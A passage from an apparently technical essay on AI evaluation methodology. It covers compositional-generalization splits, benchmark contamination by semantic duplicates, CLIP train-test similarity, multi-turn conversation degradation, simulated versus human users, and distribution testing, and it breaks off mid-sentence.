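The no-free-lunch theorems suggested that a fair novelty test should combine familiar elements in new ways. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formula. They break every item into atoms (its basic parts) and compounds (combinations of those parts). The test should contain the same atoms as the training data in similar proportions, but its compounds should be as different as possible.

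Test questions can combine familiar parts in ways that the training data does not. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The training questions contain all the parts of the test questions, but none is a "who" question about producing.

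To compare the training frequencies $P$ with the test frequencies $Q$, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient,

$$C_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For a training set $V$ and a test set $W$, with atom frequencies $\mathcal F_A$ and compound frequencies $\mathcal F_C$, the two divergences are

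$$\mathcal D_A=1-C_{0.5}\big(\mathcal F_A(V)\Vert\mathcal F_A(W)\big),\qquad \mathcal D_C=1-C_{0.1}\big(\mathcal F_C(V)\Vert\mathcal F_C(W)\big)$$

Suppose we count only one kind of compound, the pairing of a question form ("who" or "did") with a verb. (The real method counts many kinds and weights them to avoid double counting.) In the film example, no pairing occurs in both sets, so $\mathcal D_C=1$. Each question form and each verb makes up the same share of both sets, so $\mathcal D_A=0$.

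Now let the two test pairings creep into the training data at 5% each, with the original pairings making up the other 90%. In the test, each of its two pairings still has a share of 50%. Then

$$C_{0.1}=2\times0.05^{0.1}\times0.5^{0.9}\approx0.79$$

and the compound divergence drops from 1 to about 0.21. With an exponent of 0.5 it would have dropped only to 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose the smaller exponent because they cared more about whether a combination occurs in training at all than about how often.

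They applied the method to about 239,000 computer-generated questions, which a model had to translate into database queries. When they split the questions at random, as in a conventional held-out test, a Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) got 98.5% right. When they split the same questions to maximise compound divergence, it got 17.9%. Two other architectures did about as badly, even though atom divergence never exceeded 0.02. *-CFQ* (2020) reports a follow-up in which accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose, both for architectures designed for this kind of generalization and for a model pretrained on ordinary text.

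The method requires someone to know the rules that generated each item, which is a serious practical limit. Those rules are easy to know for artificial questions but not for text that people wrote. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) offers a version for questions collected from people. Even so, a divergence compares two whole datasets, so a tester can't use it to judge whether a particular item is too close to the training data.

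A recent result also casts doubt on what compound divergence measures. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept the test fixed and made the training data more varied, using 120 versions of a toy language for navigation commands. As they added new kinds of construction, accuracy on a held-out construction rose from near zero to somewhere between 60% and 90%. Compound divergence also rose, because the added constructions didn't occur in the test. High divergence therefore accompanied success, whereas in the earlier work it had accompanied failure. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the notion is "too vague" to serve as a general method. The same divergence can reflect a test that lies further from the training data or training data that prepare a model better for the test.

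### What duplicates do to scores

To measure how much duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the finished 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark meant to need similar skills. In separate runs, they trained it on the non-duplicate items from Olmo's own data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark.

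MuSR, the third benchmark in these experiments, consists of murder mysteries written from a hidden tree of facts. Its semantic duplicates tell new stories from the same tree, in some versions with changes to branches that don't affect who did it. The main results, in percent correct, were:

| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
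| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic**, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP**, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
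| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The most striking result is on MuSR, where training on semantic duplicates of one half of the benchmark raised accuracy on the other half by about 22 points but barely changed the control score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

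This is also a problem for any rule that judges items one at a time. The unseen mysteries were not duplicates of the seen ones, so a duplicate filter would have passed them as new, but the model scored far higher on them after training on others from the same generator. Some of the gain probably came from the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training examples. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, scores rose to about 82%.

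The other two benchmarks don't show the same pattern. Training on paraphrased puzzles barely changed accuracy on ZebraLogic, and a version that combined paraphrase with reordered clues and new categories lowered it by more than 8 points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves, but they also raised the control score by nearly 12 points, so at least part of the gain looks like a general improvement in programming rather than familiarity with the benchmark.

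Training on items that were merely similar brought no significant gain on any of the three. Spiesberger and colleagues infer that the gains come from duplication rather than from similar topics. For MuSR, this inference is weaker than it looks, because the closest items in Olmo's data had a similarity of only about 0.4 and included no puzzles like MuSR's. A fairer comparison would have used murder mysteries that needed different reasoning.

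There is also good evidence that similar material can help when a model gets enough of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten standard benchmarks and kept the top-ranked ones for pretraining. Across more than 500 models, this matched the performance of a strong existing selection method with less than half the computation. The researchers had removed text that overlapped with the test sets, and even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark examples. So the null result applies to brief fine-tuning, not to topical similarity in general.

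Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was higher than in a clean run by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

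The "realistic" rate needs qualification because it comes from simple Python exercises, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and mysteries made up 5% of the whole mixture. For Olmo 3, the clean and contaminated runs performed equally well on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean run got worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the MuSR control, so that control could hardly have detected a loss or a modest gain. The ZebraLogic control asks science questions, not logic puzzles. Olmo 3's original training data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in the training data. All the fine-tuned models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. They say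 their results mean that benchmark gains are "confounded", not illusory, which seems about right.

### Removing the closest images from CLIP's training data

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best. It does remarkably well on sketches and other drawings, where models trained on ImageNet photographs had done poorly. One obvious explanation is that CLIP's web-scraped training data contain images very similar to the test images.

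Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing those images and training CLIP again. They measured similarity by the cosine between image embeddings. Their threshold came from a comparison with ImageNet. For each test image $t_i$, they found its nearest neighbour in the ImageNet training set $D_S$, and then removed from the much larger web collection $D_L$ every image $x$ with

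$$s(t_i,x)>\max_{z\in D_S}s(t_i,z)$$

Each test image therefore gets its own exclusion radius, set so that no remaining web image is closer to it than the nearest ImageNet image. This avoids picking a single $\tau$ by hand.

For the sketch test, the rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Going by the trend for models trained on ImageNet, a model that does equally well on photographs would score only about 14% on sketches. Removing the close neighbours of all six test sets at once, about 12.4 million images, lowered sketch accuracy to 44.1%. Similarity accounted for some of CLIP's advantage, but most of it remained.

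Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that their rule did not remove every sketch. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the rule removed sketches of dogs that were close to it but could leave sketches of cats. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to find about 11 million renditions still in the pruned collection.

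They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs with practically no renditions among them. On test sets cleaned of stray images, this model classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random sample of the same size. It was slightly more accurate on photographs. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. They write that the follow-up "directly challenges" the 2023 conclusion. CLIP needed training images of the same general kind as the test images, though not their nearest neighbours.

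With this correction, the CLIP and MuSR results fit together better. In both cases, training on the same kind of item mattered more than training on near-copies of the test items. CLIP kept most of its ability on sketches after the closest ones were removed from its training data, because millions of other sketches remained. Olmo 3 improved on mysteries it hadn't trained on because it had trained on others of the same kind.

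The remaining differences probably come from the medium and from what "similar" means in each. The CLIP measure compares how images look and what they show. Experience with sketches in general is a large part of the skill of recognising a sketched dog. As Sculley and colleagues pointed out, a single exposure can spoil a programming problem. The training text that spoils it may look nothing like the test item. Topical similarity is therefore reasonable to measure for drawings, but it is a poor way to detect shared solutions in code.

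The experiments also differ in design. The CLIP researchers removed examples from a huge collection and trained from scratch, while Spiesberger and colleagues further trained a finished model on a concentrated set of examples. Neither group removed semantic duplicates from a language model's pretraining data and retrained the model, which would be the most direct comparison.

How much similar data a tester should exclude from training depends on the claim they want to make. Excluding semantic duplicates is enough to show that a model didn't get the answer to a particular problem from its training data. To show that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, the tester would have to exclude the whole kind, as the 2024 CLIP study did with renditions. That was feasible because people can tell a drawing from a photograph fairly reliably. The boundaries between kinds of reasoning problems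 are much less clear.

### What developers disclose

All of these rules require access to the training data $D$, which outsiders rarely have. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship language models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and found adequate information about the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of the nine had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published accounts of their own checks. Zhang and colleagues required only that a developer report something meaningful, and did not judge the quality of its method.

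A tester without access to the training data can try to infer overlap from the model's behaviour. The tester can give the model the opening of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their published order than in a shuffled order. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods depend on conditions such as enough repetition in the training data, and that a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorised. These methods also mainly detect memorised text, so they would probably miss a semantic duplicate in different words.

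Disclosure doesn't seem to have improved much since. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the filtering methods described in nine model releases, up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Every method that developers named matches text, using n-grams of 10 to 20 units. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check but doesn't explain it. They found that newer releases either don't mention filtering or refer readers to older documents. The survey doesn't cover the flagship models of late 2026, so some of their developers may be doing more.

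Describing a filter is also less informative than reporting measured overlap. A developer could truthfully report that no test item shares a 13-gram with the training data even if nearly all the semantic duplicates remained. Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap figures for every public test they report, or to release the training data. Releasing the data is more useful for finding semantic duplicates, because outsiders could then apply a better measure than the developer's own. Researchers found the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data because the data were public, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error.

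## Conversations in which the model's own replies change the test

The test items discussed so far each consist of one question and one answer. But people usually read a chatbot's reply and then write another message, so after a few exchanges the model itself has written much of its input. According to Sculley and colleagues, this kind of feedback eliminates stationarity.

### What the model receives at each turn

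Suppose a user with a goal $g$, such as changing a flight, exchanges $T$ rounds of messages with a model $f$. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply. The user's choice of what to write next is also uncertain, so let $h$ stand for its probabilities. The probability of the whole conversation is then a product of alternating user and model terms:

$$P_f(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_T,a_T\mid g)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}h(u_t\mid g,u_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\;f(a_t\mid u_1,a_1,\dots,u_t)$$

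The model's input at turn $t$ is its history plus the new message, $x_t=(u_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},u_t)$. The probability of a given input comes from the terms up to that point:

$$Q_t^f(x_t\mid g)=h(u_1\mid g)\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}f(a_s\mid x_s)\;h(u_{s+1}\mid g,x_s,a_s)$$

At turn 1 the product is empty and $f$ doesn't appear, so every model receives opening messages from the same distribution. From turn 2 onwards the formula includes $f$, so inputs at turn 5 have a different distribution from inputs at turn 1, and two models that reply differently receive different inputs at turn 5. The turns aren't independent either, because $x_5$ contains all of $x_4$.

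A model's reply can affect later turns directly, as part of the model's input, or indirectly, through the user's reaction. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, observed the effect on users when they had people question four models about passages the people couldn't see. For three of the models, 33% to 35% of the questions had no answer in the passage, compared with only 21% for the fourth, GraphFlow. GraphFlow seldom replied that it couldn't answer, so its users had more to follow up on, whether or not its answers were correct.

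Even a small risk per turn adds up over a conversation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time while the conversation is on track. After each turn there is a 5% chance that it goes off track for good, and from then on the model is right only 30% of the time. By turn 10 there have been nine chances to go wrong, so the expected accuracy is

$$0.95^9\times0.9+(1-0.95^9)\times0.3\approx0.68$$

A tester who supplies nine clean exchanges and scores only the tenth reply will report 90% accuracy. A second model with a 1% risk per turn would be right about 85% of the time at turn 10, but the same test would also give it 90%. Clean histories can therefore overstate both models' accuracy and hide a 17-point difference between them.

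### Giving the model a task piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss by splitting problems from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The split version first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will probably say three hours, and must then drop that answer when it is told about the melting.

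In this sharded simulation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the shards, picks the one that best follows the model's last reply, and rewords it to fit. Other software decides whether each reply contains an attempt at an answer and scores any attempt. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out. On problems with a right or wrong answer, the model can therefore make several attempts, while the single-message version allows only one.

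The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Two models have no summarisation results. When the instructions came one piece at a time, every model did worse on every task, except that Cohere's Command A captioned tables about equally well. When the models got all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so lost information and altered wording can't explain much of the fall.

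Laban and colleagues describe the size of the fall in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- *39%* is a relative loss. For each model, they compared its score on split instructions with its score on the full ones, task by task. On average the models kept 61% of their performance.
- *25 points* is a difference between two scores, 90% and 65%, and amounts to a relative loss of 28%. It appears in the introduction as an average, but the 15 models averaged only about 84% on the full instructions even in the four tasks with right or wrong answers, and far less in the other two. It is best treated as a rough summary.
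- *35%* appears in a caption without an explanation. It matches the fall in those four tasks, from 84.2% to 49.4% on average, which is 34.8 percentage points.

The fall from 84% to 49% is probably the most informative of these, since it includes both the starting point and the result. But the size of the fall varied widely between tasks, with average accuracy dropping from 88% to 36% on database queries but only from 87% to 60% on maths problems.

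Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could also measure how much the scores varied. They define a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting an instruction across a conversation, instead of giving it in one message, lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

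This finding helps someone deciding whether to restart a conversation, since a second try often works. But for right-or-wrong tasks, it depends largely on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on it, the same as a model that solves it every time. A model's success rate could therefore fall from 100% to 30% without any loss of aptitude, and the whole fall would count as unreliability.

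Two messages were enough to produce the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which Laban and colleagues used for several follow-up tests. Translating a German document two sentences at a time caused no comparable loss, presumably because a model can translate new sentences without revising earlier ones.

Another follow-up gives more direct evidence about feedback. After a split conversation, the simulated user repeated all the facts in one last message. GPT-4o then got 76.6% right, compared with 90.9% when it received the same facts as a list with no prior conversation. The final message held everything the model needed in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its accuracy.

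Training can reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on whole practice conversations in which each of its replies became part of the next input. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for declining to answer when the user hadn't supplied enough information. Performance on the split tasks rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

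### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Unlike a single message, a split conversation spreads the facts over several places in the text and puts the model's own replies between them. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences by editing the transcripts of finished conversations.

They used the same six tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-14B and, for comparison with the earlier work, GPT-4o. All five still did worse in split conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen, with GPT-4o at 0.193. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but lost more than Luna in conversation, so a ranking based on single messages may not hold for longer exchanges.

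The main experiment kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The average loss across the five models was about 0.19, so removing their earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of it.

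The average gain of 0.027 combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the models' own replies raised scores by 0.223 on calling software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on writing code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. Because the deletion removed useful work as well as mistakes, the average doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes alone caused.

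Deleting replies also shortens the text, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect in this subset, although a conversation history filled with one repeated word is also unnatural.

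They then edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. After each edit, the model rewrote all its later replies. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, although most individual edits made no difference. Among the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned failure into success.

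Some of those successes are probably luck. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits on each, and the models' output varied somewhat even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When they reran 60 of the most influential edits twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. The average over all 2,973 conversations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking out failures.

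Li, Li and colleagues show that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones even when the user's messages stay the same. In the notation above, they changed the replies inside the $f$ terms and held every $u_t$ fixed, so their result leaves out the user's reaction, as they acknowledge. A real user who had received a different reply might have corrected a mistake, asked something else or given up, and a replay cannot show what that user would have done. The total effect of feedback could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.027.

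### Whole conversations as test items

The IID assumption is still useful for conversations if the item is the whole conversation. Suppose a tester draws $n$ users and their goals independently from a fixed population, and each user talks to a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of other users. Let $Z_i$ be the complete $i$-th conversation and $\ell(Z_i)$ its loss, which might be 0 if the user got the right flight and 1 if not. Then $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent draws from one distribution, no matter how strongly the turns within each conversation depend on one another. Their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and Hoeffding's margin applies as before.

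Models can still be compared when each produces its own distribution of conversations, as long as the population of users and goals stays fixed. If two airline chatbots serve random samples of the same customers, the difference between their scores includes the effects of each chatbot's replies on what its customers said next. Researchers have long scored whole episodes this way in reinforcement learning, where a program's actions routinely affect its later inputs.

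Counting conversations instead of replies makes the sample smaller. A thousand ten-turn conversations contain 10,000 replies, but they guarantee only the margin for 1,000 items, ±4.3 points, rather than the ±1.4 points for 10,000. The exact loss of precision depends on how alike the turns within a conversation are, and a formula for it comes later, with the sampling methods. Repeated runs don't make up for a shortage of tasks, because ten conversations about Jay's snowballs reveal little about other problems. Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations, but all of them came from 600 instructions.

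Sculley and colleagues are therefore right that feedback breaks stationarity from turn to turn, but "fully" goes too far. Even within a conversation, some things can settle down. If the model in the earlier example had a 15% chance per turn of getting back on track, the share of conversations on track would approach

$$\frac{0.15}{0.05+0.15}=0.75$$

and accuracy would approach 75%. By turn 10 it would already be within about two points of that. The transcripts would keep getting longer, but the error rate would hardly change.

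### When one conversation affects the next

Treating conversations as independent items assumes that nothing important passes between them. Outside a laboratory, this assumption can fail in at least four ways.

Some chatbots keep notes on a user and consult them in later conversations, so a misunderstanding in one conversation can lead to a bad answer in a later one. The tester can treat all of one person's conversations with the chatbot as a single item, but then a thousand conversations with 50 people count as only 50 items, with a margin of error of ±19 points.

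If the developer updates the model on its conversations while a test is running, the model in the 500th conversation depends on the 499 before it. Freezing the model during the test prevents this, but the score then applies to the frozen version, which may soon be out of date.

Users adapt as they learn how to get better results. Laban and colleagues mention users of Cursor, a programming tool, who advise each other to start new conversations as often as possible. If this habit spreads, $h$ changes. Conversations with different people may still be independent, but a sample from last year no longer represents current users.

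Conversations can stop being independent when agents share an environment. An airline's booking agent may succeed in a test where each conversation has its own copy of the seat database. But if hundreds of copies of the agent work on one live database, one customer's booking can take the last seat that another customer needed.

Counting each larger unit, such as a household, a company or an entire database, as one sample often makes the samples approximately independent. But it also leaves fewer samples, sometimes only one. If thousands of trading agents all operate in the same market, the tester has a single market to observe, and no formula for independent samples will give a useful margin of error.

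### Recorded histories, simulated users and real people

Even with the right unit, the tester still needs someone, or something, to play the user. The main options differ in how much feedback they let into the test:

| Method | Earlier replies in the history | User's next message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | Recorded | Fixed | Hides the effects of the model's own mistakes |
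| Recorded user messages | The model's own | Fixed | Messages may stop making sense |
| Simulated user | The model's own | Responds to the model | May not behave like a person |
| Real person | The model's own | Responds to the model | Expensive and variable |

Li, Gao and colleagues compared three of these for question-answering models, using a dataset of recorded conversations between people called QuAC. The usual test supplied the recorded questions along with the recorded correct answers, so that $f$ never contributed to its own history. They also tried the recorded questions with the model's own answers, and then had people hold 1,446 live conversations with the models and judge the replies. The automatic tests used F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer:

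| Model | Recorded answers (F1) | Model's own answers (F1) | Real people (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order of the models can be compared across them. GraphFlow beat BERT with recorded answers but lost to it with real people. BERT also came out ahead when each model's own answers were used.

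However, the recorded questions may not fit the model's own answers. Li, Gao and colleagues examined 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the recorded questions no longer worked after the model's answers. If a model can't name a band's first song, for example, the "it" in the next recorded question, "How did it fare?", has nothing to refer to. These were small models that answered by copying passages from a text, and current models would presumably make fewer mistakes. But even a correct answer can make the next question unusable if it gives a different fact from the recorded answer.

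Simulated users avoid this by writing each message in response to the model. They are also cheap. Laban and colleagues spent about \$5,000 on their 200,000 conversations, or 2.5 cents each. However, the simulations may not predict what would happen with people.

The largest direct comparison of simulated and human users is fairly discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks in which an AI agent handles flight bookings or retail orders. In the study, 451 people played the customer, and then 31 language models played the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

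The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers up front, and they were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, simulated users were also more cooperative and wordier than the users in reference dialogues. A language-model judge still scored the two almost equally for clarity and awareness of context, so automatic judging is apparently not a good enough check on simulated users.

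The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so the simulated success rate on this set was 50% by design. When participants in the United States played the customer, the rate was 45.2%, which looks like close agreement.

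The agreement comes mostly from errors that cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The weighted average gap across all difficulty levels was 15.1 points. Chance accounts for some of this, since the levels were based on just five simulated runs per task, and an agent can easily fail five times at a task that isn't impossible.

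The simulations were also less accurate for some people than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among younger participants, the success rates for India, Kenya and Nigeria fell between those of the two American groups, and Seshadri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between countries. A simulator of the average customer can therefore hide failures that mainly affect one group, which is a problem of target match as much as of realism.

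*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) offers more favourable evidence. It collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with one of nine models, and compared people's ratings of the models with ratings from simulated conversations. When a model was prompted to act as the user, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means perfect agreement about the order. Adding a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences and writing style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

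These correlations are high enough to be useful for ranking models, but Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same human conversations that the simulations were supposed to match. A tester with a new product won't have those conversations yet. Correlations also don't change when a simulator raises every model's score by the same amount, so the simulated users could still be easier on the models than real users are.

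A more difficult simulated user isn't necessarily a more realistic one. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on real chat logs to write the user's side of a conversation. It predicted what people wrote much better than prompted assistants did. When UserLM-8b replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the GPT-4o assistant's performance fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic.

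Zhou and colleagues doubt this for customer service. In that setting, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most general-purpose models did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which they attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following its role. Both groups may be right about their own tasks, since simulating a user with a short coding request is much easier than simulating a customer with an order history and a list of conditions.

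*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found that the accuracy of two models alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them. The study used 396 multiple-choice questions to test the models alone, people alone, and people working with the models in 7,336 conversations. Part of the reason may be that people don't tell the model everything they know. According to Laban and colleagues, *ChatBench* participants gave the model the complete question only 34% of the time.

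Tests with human users have their own weaknesses. The people in these experiments were mostly paid to act out an assigned task, so they had less at stake than someone who has really missed a flight. Results also vary greatly from person to person. When two people in the SimulatorArena experiment worked on the same maths problem with the same model, only one of them reached the correct answer in 35% of pairs. Testers therefore need many people, and Dou and colleagues paid about \$10,000 for their 909 conversations, or \$11 each.

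Combining simulated users with real people is usually more sensible than relying on either alone. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on part of their human data, and its correlation with human results on other questions rose by more than 20 points. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the people repeating the tasks should include speakers of different dialects, because a check on one group of users may miss the largest errors.

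## Whether anyone can test that two distributions of text are the same

Checking whether simulated users write like real ones means comparing two distributions of text. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of test "arguably vacuous" because there are so many possible strings.

They don't specify which distributions they mean, and at least three comparisons matter for evaluation:

- *Test set and training data.* This is training match, which Sculley and colleagues seem mainly to have in mind.
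- *Test set and real use.* This is target match.
- *Two models.* A cloud company may serve an altered copy of a well-known model, and a score measured on the original may not apply to the copy.

The number of possible texts is the same in all three cases, but what the tester can access differs greatly, and that matters more.

### Total variation distance

A test of equality needs some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the total variation distance, which Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, define as

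$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_{S}\big(P(S)-Q(S)\big)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $S$ can be any set of texts, such as all texts that contain a question mark, and $P(S)$ is the probability that a text drawn from $P$ belongs to it. The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often the answer to any yes-or-no question about a text is "yes". It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. If two models answer a prompt only with "yes" or "no", and one answers "yes" 50% of the time and the other 90%, the distance between their output distributions is 0.4.

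For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected errors on two populations differ by at most the total variation distance between them. So if a test were within 0.02 of real use by this measure, an expected error of 10% on the test would mean between 8% and 12% in real use.

When the distance is large, the difference in error can be large, but it doesn't have to be. If a tester replaced every customer's name with an invented one, the test messages might have no texts in common with the real ones. The distance would then be 1, but the model might still make the same number of mistakes.

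### Why the number of possible texts seems to matter

Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words and word fragments). A reply of 250 tokens is an ordinary length for a chatbot. The number of possible replies of that length is

$$128{,}256^{250}\approx10^{1277}$$

By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

A tester who has only samples, and assumes nothing about the distributions, has to rely on repeats. Suppose there are a million possible texts. One source picks uniformly from all of them, and another picks uniformly from a random half that the tester doesn't know. The distance between the sources is large, at 0.5. But in 100 samples, the expected number of matching pairs is only about 0.005 for the first source and 0.01 for the second, so the tester will almost certainly see 100 different texts from each and be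 unable to tell the sources apart. With 5,000 samples from each, the tester can expect about 12 matching pairs from the first source and 25 from the second, which is enough to start distinguishing them.

Paninski made this idea exact in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proving that on the order of $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to tell whether a distribution over $n$ outcomes is uniform or at least $\varepsilon$ away from uniform, and that no test can do this with substantially fewer.

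Comparing two unknown distributions is harder. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that the number of samples required is proportional to

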